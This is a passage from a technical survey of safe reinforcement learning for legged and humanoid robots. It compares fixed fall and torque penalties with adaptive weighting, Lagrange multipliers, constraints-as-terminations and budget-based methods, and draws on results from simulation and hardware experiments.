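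ROGER, short for Reward-Oriented Gains via Embodied Regulation, sets the weights according to how close the robot is to its limits. The calculation has three steps:

- For each type of tilt, it makes a cautious estimate from recent attempts, with a margin of three standard deviations, and divides this by the limit.
- It squares these ratios and adds them up. The total, capped at 1, is Δ.
- Speed gets a weight of 1 − Δ. The penalties share the remaining weight Δ in proportion to their squared ratios.

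If roll is at half its limit and pitch is zero, Δ is 0.25, so speed has a weight of 0.75 and roll has 0.25. The weight on speed drops to 0.19 at 90 per cent of the limit and to zero at the limit, so there the robot learns only to reduce its tilt. ROGER recalculates the weights for every moment of the stride, so speed can count for more when the body is steady and less when it usually leans.

ROGER reached a final speed of 0.6 metres per second, equal to that of the robot trained on speed alone and twice the fixed penalty's speed of about 0.3. The paper describes this gain as 50 per cent, which does not match those figures. The safety results do not show a clear difference between ROGER and the fixed penalty. If both had the same true violation rate, and violations were independent, a split at least this favourable to ROGER would occur by chance about one time in nine.

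The fixed penalty therefore met the safety requirement but reduced speed, as one would expect from a penalty that also applies to small tilts in safe gaits. ROGER barely penalizes small tilts because its penalty weight grows with the square of the tilt.

The comparison isolates the effect of the weighting rule, because the robot, the learner and the measured quantities stayed the same. But it does not show that the weights have to change during training. A fixed formula that penalises large tilts much more steeply than small ones might recover some of the lost speed. Changing the weights during training is also not always enough, since CRPO does this and was no faster than the fixed penalty.

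Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong then trained a physical B1 from scratch with ROGER. In five trials of just under an hour each, the robot never fell and its tilt stayed below 10 degrees. It reached 0.3 metres per second after about 40 minutes, while dragging a 15-kilogram safety frame attached by slack ropes. They did not run the fixed penalty on the real robot, so these trials show only that ROGER works on it. A grid search for a fixed weight would be much riskier on a 60-kilogram robot, because any poor weight could make it fall.

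ROGER's guarantees assume that small changes in behaviour have small effects on tilt. A simulated one-legged hopper breaks this assumption. With ROGER, it hopped 20 per cent further and used 57 per cent less torque than with Gymnasium's default reward, but ROGER could not rule out falls. Nobody had tuned the default weights to meet the paper's limits on torque and tilt, so this result is weaker evidence against fixed weights than the B1 comparison.

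Other experiments with constrained methods on four-legged robots had far more violations. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong cite results from *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion* (2023), by Lee, Schroth and colleagues, in which CRPO had about 960 violations per 1,000 attempts and a method based on logarithmic barriers had about 1,300. These figures cover only constrained methods, so they do not show whether a fixed penalty would have done better. CRPO had no violations on the B1, and this difference suggests that the task and the limits matter at least as much as the method.

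### Nine training runs to find three weights

Kim and colleagues describe how an engineer might tune fixed weights one at a time. A simulated robot had to trot at more than 1 metre per second. Trained only on speed and torque, it scraped its body or shins on the ground, its feet slipped, and it did not trot. The engineer first added a penalty for contact with any part other than the feet:

| Weight on body contact | Rate of body contact | Speed reward |
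|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

This result is the closest of the legged robot results described here to a test of a failure penalty, because a good gait can avoid body contact entirely. As the theory predicts, larger penalty weights worked better, and a weight more than 30,000 times the weight on speed did not disrupt learning.

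Slipping was harder to fix, because a robot can always slip less by moving more cautiously. A penalty weight of 10,000 reduced the slip speed from 1.23 to 0.05 metres per second but lowered the speed reward to 0.78. A weight of 1,000 was a reasonable compromise, with a slip speed of 0.09 and a speed reward of 0.92. The engineer then added a penalty for departing from a trot. At a weight of 10,000, this produced the right gait, but the slip speed rose to 0.12 and the speed reward fell to 0.87.

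The engineer did find fixed weights that gave this result, but it took nine training runs. With limits on contact, slip and gait in place of the penalties, it took three, and the final robot was slightly faster and slipped slightly less. The figure of nine depends on the starting weight, since someone who began at 10,000 would have skipped several runs.

### Moving the same weights to another robot

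Kim and colleagues also tested whether reward weights tuned for one robot suit another. They built a conventional reward with 12 terms for Raibo, a four-legged robot, and tuned it until the simulated robot walked well. Then they applied it to a simulated ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy and has differently shaped legs. They changed only the torque weight, scaling it automatically for the robot's mass.

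On a new robot, the ANYmal C, the first controller followed commands poorly and held the joints far from their intended positions. Its reward penalised such positions, but on this robot the penalty was too small to matter. A second controller, trained with three reward terms and 11 limits, transferred well.

On Raibo itself, the controller trained with the conventional reward did at least as well as the one with limits. Its error in following commands was 0.36, compared with 0.50. Most of that difference came from the formula for the tracking reward, since the errors were 0.36 and 0.37 when both used a similar formula.

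The test isolates the effect of reusing a whole set of weights on a new robot. The researchers did not retune the weights for ANYmal C, so good weights may exist for that robot but would have to be found again.

The researchers still had to do some tuning even with the limits. Across seven robots, from an 11-kilogram quadruped to the humanoid Atlas, the torque weight, corrected for mass, ranged from 0.001 to 0.03. The researchers also adjusted limits such as foot clearance to the size of the robot. For the barrier that enforces the limits, one fixed steepness setting worked for all seven robots. A tenth of that value made the robots too cautious, and ten times that value made them violate some limits.

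The real Raibo and a smaller robot, Mini-cheetah, walked over stairs, slippery slopes and loose planks using controllers trained with limits. In about 25 minutes of recordings from Raibo, joint angles, speeds and torques stayed well within their limits. The researchers did not test the 12-term reward on hardware.

### Fixed and learned weights on motor power

*Value constrained model-free continuous control* studies a penalty that applies at every step. In it, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) simulated the Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors, on rough ground with noisy sensors and delayed commands. The goal was to walk at a given speed with as little motor power as possible. The fixed-weight agents received

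min(speed, target) − α · power

at each step, so they gained nothing by exceeding the target. The alternative was a Lagrange multiplier on a minimum-speed requirement, with a neural network supplying a different multiplier for each state. The table gives the average speed in metres per second, followed by the power in watts, over four training runs.

| Target speed | α = 0.003 | α = 0.001 | α = 0.0003 | α = 0.0001 | Learned weight |
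|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 / 36 | 0.09 / 104 | 0.17 / 112 | 0.20 / 245 | 0.11 / 127 |
| 0.3 | 0 / 50 | 0.36 / 155 | 0.46 / 213 | 0.54 / 430 | 0.34 / 90 |
| 0.5 | 0 / 61 | 0.63 / 251 | 0.63 / 333 | 0.76 / 808 | 0.55 / 143 |
| No upper limit | 0 / 55 | 1.25 / 775 | 1.24 / 1,557 | 1.24 / 1,656 | – |

With the largest fixed weight, the robot stood still at every target speed. With the smaller fixed weights, it usually walked too fast and used more power than it did with the learned weight. The exception was a target speed of 0.1, where the robot came equally close to the target with α = 0.001 and used less power.

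When the reward for speed had no upper limit, the robot either stood still or ran to the end of the course, and none of the four weights produced a moderate speed. This resembles the jump between extreme policies that a weighted sum can cause, although a weight between 0.001 and 0.003 might have produced a moderate speed.

The figures also help explain why the fixed weights did worse. At a target of 0.5 and α = 0.003, standing still scores about −0.18 per step, because the motors still draw 61 watts. The gait found with the learned weight would score about 0.07 under the same formula, so training with the fixed weight had missed a better policy. At a target of 0.1, standing still scores −0.11 and the learned gait −0.28, so standing still was preferable.

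The same holds at more moderate weights. With α = 0.001 and a target of 0.5, the fixed-weight agent scored about 0.25 per step, while the learned gait would have scored about 0.36 on the same objective. These estimates leave out momentary drops below the target speed and any separate penalty for legs hitting the body. The learned weight produced better solutions even to the problems that the fixed-weight agents were solving. Much of its advantage seems to come from the training process, and the table does not show that the fixed weights were unsuitable.

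No tested weight suited every speed when a single agent had to walk at any commanded speed from 0 to 0.5. With a weight of α = 0.0003, the agent matched a command of 0.5 almost exactly but walked at 0.31 when the command was 0.1. With α = 0.001, it matched the command of 0.1 but reached only 0.4 when the command was 0.5. Even with the learned method, the robot alternated between moving too slowly and too fast for much of the training when the method used one multiplier for all states.

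All the walking results are from simulation. The only real robot Bohez and colleagues used was an arm that had to reach a target while keeping an object in view.

### An energy limit for a humanoid

In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 centimetres tall, in simulation with nine fixed energy penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1. None gave a satisfactory balance between energy savings and stability. Small weights did not reduce energy use, and large ones made the robot unstable and prone to falling, much as a weight of 10 did on the simulated hopper.

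The researchers' own method, ECO, uses Lagrange multipliers to enforce two limits, one on energy and one on the difference between left and right leg movements. In simulation, walking at about 0.1 metres per second took 2.2 watts with ECO and 3.1 with PPO. On the real robot, at about 0.12 metres per second, power averaged 1.7 watts over ten runs for ECO, 3.9 for PPO and 9.1 for a conventional controller that plans its movements with a model. The researchers chose runs with similar speeds because speed affects power. Of the studies described here, this is the only one that compares fixed and adjusted weights numerically on a real legged robot.

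ECO differed from the PPO baseline in more than the energy weight. It adjusted the weight on left-right symmetry, which PPO kept constant, and discounted future energy use much more heavily than future reward, with a factor of 0.90 compared with 0.994. ECO's controller was more efficient on hardware, but because of these other differences, it is unclear how much of the gain came from adjusting the energy weight.

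Another comparison suggests that the weight does not have to adjust. P3O, a method that applies a constant weight to the amount by which a cost exceeds its limit, met both limits with a weight of 1 and used about as much energy as ECO, although it took longer to learn. Stating the limit may therefore have mattered more than adjusting the weight. A fixed-weight barrier method was more sensitive to the choice of weight. It broke the energy limit at a weight of 1 and met it at 10, but with shorter attempts.

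ECO still requires a search, but over energy limits instead of energy weights. Huang and colleagues started from the PPO controller's consumption of about 100 joules per attempt and tested limits from 20 to 100 joules. The lowest limit that gave stable walking in a reasonable training time was 60 joules. A designer can interpret a limit in joules more easily than an energy weight of 0.01, and can measure whether the robot stays within that limit.

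The approach did not work well with more limits. When the researchers added limits on foot clearance, foot speed at contact and self-collision, the robot stayed upright for a much shorter time, and no method met the self-collision limit. ECO's final reward keeps a fixed penalty of 1 point for self-collision and small fixed penalties for hard or sliding footsteps.

### Clipping the reward and starting gently

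Engineers who keep fixed weights often have to stop the robot from avoiding penalties by falling early or standing still.

Setting negative totals to zero removes the incentive to fall early. For one of their comparison controllers, which imitates recorded movements, Xing and colleagues define the task reward as

max(1.5 · a + 0.5 · b − 0.0003 · c, 0)

where a and b measure how well the robot matches its commanded velocity and turning rate, and c is the squared change in its action. They do not explain the clipping, but its effect is easy to work out. For the earlier robot that lost 0.5 points at every step, clipping would make those steps worth zero, so falling would no longer save it anything.

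Clipping also weakens the penalties. A step worth −0.1 and a step worth −5 both become zero, so the agent gets no signal that the second is worse. Once a step's total is negative, increasing a penalty's weight doesn't change the clipped reward. A termination penalty inside the clipped sum would mostly disappear too, so the designer has to add it after the clipping.

The usual way to discourage standing still is to start with small penalties and raise them. Both *GeCCo* and MacGlashan et al. used this approach.

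Several of the adjustable methods described above start with weak penalties or loose limits. The learned weight on the Minitaur initially put almost all the emphasis on speed, and the robot reduced its power use only after it could walk fast enough. ECO's multipliers start at zero. Kim and colleagues initially relax any limit that the robot cannot yet meet, then tighten it as the robot improves. The fixed penalties in the Minitaur and BRUCE experiments applied at full strength from the start, which may explain part of the difference in results.

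Huang and colleagues could test this by training two new robots with the energy multiplier that ECO settles on. One would use that multiplier from the start of training, and the other would build up to it on a fixed schedule. If only the second robot learned to walk efficiently, the multiplier would be suitable and the problem would be applying it too early.

Starting with a small penalty usually leads to more violations early in training. When ECO's multiplier rose slowly, the robot initially used more energy. Early violations are harmless in simulation, but a real robot that learns to walk under a small fall penalty may fall many times before the penalty reaches its full weight.

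## Methods that replace or adjust the fixed penalty

A designer may know how often a robot is allowed to fall but not which penalty would keep it to that rate. Several methods let the learning algorithm balance reward against safety, either by adjusting the penalty during training or without using one, though the designer still has to choose other numbers.

### A weight that follows the measured risk

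With a Lagrange multiplier, the designer states a limit η on the probability of failure, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty weight λ until the agent meets it. After each batch of attempts, the algorithm measures the current risk ρ and applies the update

λ ← max(0, λ + k · (ρ − η))

where k is a step size. The agent trains with the new weight until the next update. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes λ as a learned price of violations.

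Suppose the limit is 5 per cent, k is 100 and λ starts at zero:

- The robot falls in 45 per cent of attempts, so λ rises by 100 · 0.40, to 40.
- It then falls in 25 per cent of attempts, so λ rises by another 20, to 60.
- It then falls in 4 per cent of attempts, so λ drops by 1, to 59.

If a weight of 40 is enough to hold the risk at 5 per cent, the current weight is almost 50 per cent too high. At 1 point per update, it will take 19 more updates to reach 40, and the robot will be too cautious until then.

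### Overshoot and oscillation

The weight λ overshoots because it keeps rising as long as the risk is above the limit. It peaks just as the risk gets back down to the limit, and the high weight then pushes the risk well below it. λ then falls until the risk rises back to the limit, and the low weight lets the risk climb well above it again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, show this pattern in a simulated four-legged robot that presses buttons. The cost and λ oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart.

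They also explain that curvature in the return and the risk can stop the oscillation. In continuous time, the policy and the multiplier together behave like a weight on a spring, and this curvature provides the damping. The earlier robot that chose by coin toss between a cautious and a reckless policy has no such damping, because its return and risk both change linearly with the probability of recklessness. Under the plain update, that probability would oscillate around the correct value indefinitely.

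Stooke and colleagues add damping with a PID controller, a standard three-term tool from control engineering. The integral term is the ordinary update, which accumulates past violations. The proportional term depends only on the current violation, so it disappears as soon as the agent is back at the limit. The derivative term responds to how fast the cost is rising. With these terms, the button-pressing robot's oscillations died down and it had far fewer violations.

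The designer must now choose three coefficients instead of one step size, and a strong immediate response can itself cause oscillation. According to *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021), a large penalty on the shortfall in safety tends to produce rapid oscillations and frequent violations, while a small one still allows serious violations.

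### When no policy can meet the limit

A worse problem is that the multiplier keeps growing if too many attempts begin in unviable states. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent, but 6 per cent of attempts start in states from which a fall is certain. Even a perfect policy then exceeds the limit by 1 percentage point. With k = 100, λ rises by at least 1 at every update and is at least 10,000 after 10,000 updates, although no weight could prevent those falls.

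A limit of zero has a similar effect even if every starting state is viable. The measured risk can never be below zero, so every accident during exploration raises λ permanently.

CPPO's multiplier, λ, kept rising on the hopper and the fighter jet. CPPO adjusts λ with a PID controller, but So and Fan found that damping could not help because λ was not oscillating. Changing the three PID coefficients only changed how quickly it rose. Dividing the whole objective by 1 + λ keeps the updates from growing, but at λ = 999 it also reduces the task's weight to a thousandth. Capping λ stops the growth too, but once λ reaches the cap, the agent is training with a fixed penalty.

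The growth can also be temporary. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the accumulated term rises rapidly when the limit is tight and the first policies are unsafe. It replaces this running total of violations with a running average. If the risk stays 40 percentage points over the limit for 100 updates, the total reaches 40 but the average never exceeds 0.4. However, the average falls to zero when the agent stays exactly at the limit, and the weight falls with it. An agent that needs a positive weight to stay safe will therefore settle slightly above the limit.

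### Testing a multiplier against fixed weights

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) combines a multiplier with an ordinary learning algorithm. At each step the agent receives r − λc, where r is the reward, λ is the multiplier and c is the cost, and a value network learns to predict this penalised reward. The multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Its update uses the measured cost of whole episodes, so errors in the value network do not directly affect the multiplier.

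The method, RCPO, provably converges to a policy within the limit under certain conditions. The most important condition is that any policy at which cost reduction could get stuck is already within the limit. Unavoidable failures can break this condition, because even the policy with the lowest cost may then exceed the limit. The proof also does not guarantee that the final policy is the best one within the limit.

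In one test, a simulated Mars rover crossed a grid of rocks, where shorter paths carried a higher risk of a crash. The multiplier was the penalty for crashing. The rover learned a safer path when the tolerated risk of a crash was 1 per cent than when it was 50 per cent. RCPO learned faster and more steadily than a standard multiplier method that lacked the penalised value network, but the test did not compare it with fixed penalties.

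Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100 on six simulated robots, which had to keep their average motor torque below 25 per cent. For each robot, the table shows the fixed weight that earned the most reward within the limit.

| Robot | Best fixed weight | Torque / reward, fixed weight | Torque / reward, RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 100 | 2.4% / 12 | 24% / 73 |
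| Walker2d | 0 | 24.6% / 3,364 | 25.2% / 592 |
| Hopper | 0.1 | 15.7% / 866 | 26% / 1,139 |
| Humanoid | none | – | 24.3% / 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 13.9% / −0.4 | 26.7% / 1,547 |
| Ant | 0.1 | 16.6% / 1,012 | 15.2% / 1,032 |

RCPO usually came much closer to the limit and earned more reward, although it slightly exceeded the limit on three robots. The fixed weights had little chance of matching it because none fell between 0.00001 and 0.1, a ten-thousandfold gap. On HalfCheetah, torque was 41 per cent at the lower of these weights and 14 per cent at the higher, so a weight in between might have worked well.

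On Walker2d, RCPO's multiplier, which adjusts the penalty weight during training, made the results worse. The robot trained without a penalty stayed within the limit and earned almost six times as much reward as the one trained with RCPO, so RCPO failed to find a better policy that met the limit.

Multipliers are more useful when there are many requirements to balance. In *Constraints as Rewards* (2025), Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues taught a robot with six wheeled, telescopic legs to stand up using only constraints and no task reward. The weight on not falling settled early because the robot soon learned to avoid falls. The weights on its final pose, body contact and leg speed kept rising, while the weight on keeping the body level rose and then fell. The physical robot stood up from all 19 starting poses tested. Five hand-designed rewards, each with a fall penalty of 1, failed in simulation,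 but the researchers do not rule out that some other reward would work.

### Penalising before the limit

A multiplier starts to rise only after the agent has broken the limit. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, add a penalty that grows as the agent's expected cost approaches the limit from below. Its effective weight is

1 / (w · distance to the limit), up to a maximum of w

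With w = 20, the weight is 0.1 when the cost is 0.5 units below the limit, 1 at 0.05 units below, and 20 just before the limit and anywhere above it. Capping the weight prevents the very large updates that a standard logarithmic barrier causes near the limit, but an agent over the limit then faces a fixed penalty per unit of excess. If w is too small, the agent can still gain by exceeding the limit.

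On four simulated robots with a limit on speeding, the method finished within the limit and earned more return than TRPO with a multiplier. It was also more consistent. On HalfCheetah, where the limit was 450, its average cost was 432 with an uncertainty of 16, while TRPO with a multiplier averaged 515 with an uncertainty of 294. Yang and colleagues also gave the agent a bonus for exploring near the limit, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the early penalty.

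Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a penalty that increases gradually. If x is the cost minus the limit, the agent loses

p · x when x is above zero, and p · α · (exp(x/α) − 1) when x is below zero

The lower expression is negative, so an agent below the limit receives a small bonus, which levels off as the agent gets safer. The setting α controls how early the pressure to become safer begins. Half a unit below the limit, this pressure is 37 per cent of its full strength when α = 0.5 but less than 1 per cent when α = 0.1. This fits the experiments, in which α = 0.1 gave higher rewards but frequent violations. The researchers used a different α for each of three groups of tasks.

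The weight p is still fixed. According to a theorem in the paper, the method solves the constrained problem if p is at least as large as the best Lagrange multiplier, which the designer does not know in advance. Even this guarantee seems too strong, because solving the problem exactly generally requires a penalty with a sharp corner at the limit, and this one is smooth. For example, if p is twice the best multiplier, α is 0.5, and return rises by the same amount with each unit of cost, the agent stops about 0.35 units below the limit and gives up return it was allowed to earn.

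### Cutting off future reward

Another approach makes the cost of a violation depend on how much reward the agent still expects. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, treat each violation as if it ended the attempt with some probability δ. The simulated robot carries on, but the learning algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ. For each constraint,

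δ = p_max · min(1, violation / largest recent violation)

and the algorithm uses the highest δ among all the constraints. The designer chooses p_max, the highest termination probability that a constraint can cause.

Suppose a motor exceeds its torque limit by 1 newton metre, the largest recent excess was 2, and p_max is 0.25. Then δ is 0.125. If the robot's expected future reward is 80, the violation reduces it by 10, and if it is 800, the violation reduces it by 100. A designer can therefore multiply the task reward by ten without retuning the penalty. After 20 steps with the same violation, only 7 per cent of the later reward is left.

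The penalty is also limited to the reward the agent still expects to earn. The earlier lunge collected 182 points before its fall, compared with 100 for careful walking, so cutting off all reward from the moment of the fall would not deter it. CaT would need a constraint that detects the lunge within its first ten steps, while it has still earned less than 100. Rewards also have to be positive, or the robot would again gain by ending the attempt early.

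The CaT experiments used Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with more than 60 constraint terms. The constraints on knee or body collisions and hard footsteps had p_max = 1 throughout training. For the others, such as those on torque and joint speed, p_max rose from 0.05 to 0.25. The table shows the results on flat ground in simulation, averaged over four runs.

| Method | Reward | Time over the torque limit |
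|---|---|---|
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |
| N-P3O, a penalty on the excess over each limit | 593 | 8% |
| p_max = 1 for every constraint | 0 | – |
| Certain termination after any violation | 0 | – |

The two strict versions learned nothing. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always breaks some constraint, so ending the episode with certainty at every violation removes the reward it needs to learn from. When δ rises gradually with the size of the violation, the robot still earns more reward by reducing it. The robot could walk when trained with the other methods, so the failure lies in training, as it does for agents that stand still under a large penalty.

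On the physical robot, CaT succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts at stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body. It often failed to climb stairs sideways, with a success rate of 42.5 per cent. When the researchers made following the commanded speed a constraint too, that rate doubled to 85 per cent, but the time spent over the torque limit rose from 0.3 to 1.8 per cent. They did not test an ordinary reward with well-tuned fixed penalties.

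CaT and PPO with a multiplier also failed to teach the six-legged robot to stand up in the experiment by Ishihara and colleagues. Both failed again on a simple pendulum when the constraint applied only to its final angle. For CaT, a likely reason is that a violation at the last step leaves no future reward to cut off.

### A biped and a humanoid

Bolt is a small two-legged robot with point feet and no arms, so it cannot stand still on flat soles or swing its arms for balance. Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues trained it in simulation with CaT in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025). The constraints ruled out body collisions and turning upside down, limited torque and posture, and required one foot on the ground at a time.

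The controller worked on the real Bolt robot without further training. Bolt recovered when somebody pulled a carpet from under it. The researchers also pushed it more than 300 times, increasing the force until it fell. It best withstood pushes from behind and the sides. After retraining with a different gait constraint, it made more than 50 jumps in a row. It drifted from its commanded speed, partly because it had no speed sensor.

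These results show that CaT can handle a very unstable robot, but Roux and colleagues did not compare it with a fixed penalty. They also found that the constraints were not enough without an accurate simulation, since the real robot collapsed immediately if the simulation left out realistic joint friction.

Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, extend CaT so that δ starts to rise before a violation. Their method, DeCap, limits the speed, acceleration and torque of each joint and how quickly its commands change. Once a quantity passes 70 per cent of its limit, the termination probability is

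δ = p_max · (1 − (1 − u)²)

where u rises from 0 at 70 per cent of the limit to 1 at the limit. For an arm joint with p_max = 0.5, δ is 0.375 at 85 per cent of the limit and 0.5 at the limit. Above the limit it rises further, to at most 1. A logarithmic barrier, by contrast, would grow without bound as the joint approached its limit.

In simulation, DeCap's arm commands changed too fast in 0.12 per cent of steps, compared with 1.43 per cent for CaT. This comparison is unfair to CaT, because the researchers applied the looser leg limits to the whole body when training it. A policy trained with fixed smoothness penalties exceeded the limit in 0.18 per cent of steps and followed the commanded speed as well as DeCap did.

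Most of DeCap's advantage came from giving the arms and legs separate limits. Separate limits alone cut the average rate of change in arm commands from 1.72 radians per second under the fixed penalties to 0.83, and adding the early penalty cut it to 0.65. Starting the penalty too early, at 50 per cent of each limit, made training collapse, and the arms exceeded their acceleration limit in 3.5 per cent of steps instead of 0.1.

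On a physical Unitree G1, the arms moved more smoothly with DeCap than with the fixed penalties. With a 1.2-kilogram load in one hand, the robot completed every DeCap run without help, while an operator had to step in during the comparison runs. Panchal and colleagues set limits on smoothness, not on falling, so the experiment does not show how well an early penalty prevents falls.

### A cost budget in place of a weight

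The epigraph form, which So and Fan used to control the hopper and the fighter jet, removes the weight from the objective. As before, h is positive only in the failure set. Let z be a budget for the total cost of the task. The agent tries to make the following number as small as possible:

max(worst h on the trajectory, total cost − z)

The result is zero or less only if the agent never enters the failure set and stays within its budget. The best safe behaviour is therefore the one found with the smallest budget that makes this possible. In an invented example, a robot has three routes:

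| Route | Total cost | Worst h | Result for z = 10 | Result for z = 14 | Result for z = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.3 | **0.3** | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Careful | 14 | −0.1 | 4 | **0** | −0.1 |
| Very careful | 30 | −0.5 | 20 | 16 | **−0.5** |

With a budget of 10, the robot takes the fast route, and the positive result shows that the budget is too small. With a budget of 40, it wastes effort on extra safety. The smallest budget that works is 14, at which the robot takes the careful route.

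The algorithm trains one policy for a whole range of budgets. It draws a random starting state and a random budget z between 0 and an upper bound, and gives z to the policy as an extra input. At each step it subtracts the cost just incurred from z, so z is always the remaining budget. After training, it finds the smallest workable budget for many states by repeatedly halving the search range, then trains a second network to predict that budget from the state.

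In a weighted sum, raising λ from 1 to 1,000 makes the safety part of each update 1,000 times as large. Changing z in the epigraph form doesn't scale the updates this way, because the objective subtracts z as a constant, which doesn't affect how steeply the cost or h changes with the policy. It only determines which of the two terms is larger, and therefore which one the agent tries to reduce. From a doomed starting state, h stays positive for every budget, but this doesn't make any number grow during training. The units of h still matter, because measuring it in centimetres instead of metres makes its updates 100 times as large.

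A poor choice of budget can still produce a controller that fails at its task. With the constant budget that gave the fighter jet its highest safety rate, the jet reached and held its target in only 2 per cent of runs. Using predicted budgets avoided this problem but made the jet slightly less safe, which So and Fan attribute to small prediction errors.

The worst value of h also doesn't depend on how long a violation lasts, so a brief violation counts the same as a long one of the same size. The method suits failures that must never happen, but it cannot express a limit such as one fall in 100 attempts.

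### Learning what the agent can still reach

Reachability methods use a similar idea to work out whether the agent can still reach its goal safely. If g is zero or less at the goal and positive elsewhere, the value of a state x is

V(x) = max(h(x), min(g(x), V(next state)))

The value V of a state x is zero or less only if the agent can reach the goal from x without entering the failure set on the way. A future violation of 0.3 counts as 0.3 at every step that leads to it, whereas a discounted penalty shrinks with the delay. In principle, this removes the reason slow failures need such large penalties.

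This value function does not include the cost of reaching the goal. In RC-PPO, So and colleagues therefore add two numbers to the state: a flag that changes permanently once the agent enters the failure set, and the remaining cost budget z. The agent succeeds only if it reaches the goal without entering the failure set or exceeding the budget. The algorithm learns a policy for many budgets, then looks for the smallest budget that still allows success.

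RC-PPO also avoids the problem of choosing a cost limit when the agent is rewarded for reaching the goal. If the limit is too low, no policy can meet it and training may become unstable, but if it is very high, the agent can ignore the cost. RC-PPO instead finds the lowest feasible cost for each starting state.

The theory assumes deterministic dynamics and a task that ends at a goal, so it does not directly cover a robot that has to keep walking. When outcomes are random, a policy may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with the same budget, so the version by Pan and colleagues is designed to reach a stated probability of success. Both versions approximate the value function with neural networks, which can blur the boundary of the viability kernel as they do with a penalty.

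### What the designer still has to choose

| Method | Choices left to the designer |
|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Failure set and weight |
| Lagrange multiplier | Failure set, risk limit, and step size or three PID coefficients, often with a cap on the weight |
| Penalty before the limit | Cost and its limit, maximum or fixed weight, and how early the penalty starts |
| CaT | A limit for each constraint, termination probabilities and how they change during training, and a positive reward |
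| Epigraph form | A measure of distance to the failure set, task cost, and an upper bound on the budget |
| RC-PPO | The same as for the epigraph form, plus a measure of distance to the goal |

Limits on risk or torque, like ECO's energy limit, are easier to interpret and check than a penalty weight. A budget has the same units as the task cost, so a rough upper bound is often easy to find. Step sizes, PID coefficients and termination probabilities have no physical meaning of this kind, so designers usually have to set them by trial and error.

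### Failures during training

Removing the fixed weight does not make any of these methods safe while the agent is learning. A multiplier that starts at zero allows many early failures, like any penalty that starts small. Stooke and colleagues point out that the convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. The Minmax penalty also starts small and grows with the agent's experience.

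CaT allows most kinds of violation early in training because the strict versions could not learn. The epigraph and reachability methods have to visit unsafe states to learn those states' values. The physical quadruped that learned to walk with ROGER never fell, but its task was fairly gentle.

The controllers trained with CaT, DeCap and the constraint-only method learned in simulation before they ran on real robots. A robot that has to learn on hardware needs separate protection. Chane-Sane and colleagues mention earlier methods that replace a dangerous action with a safe one before the robot carries it out. The designer of such a safeguard has to know which actions are dangerous, and for most legged robots that requires at least an estimate of the viability kernel.
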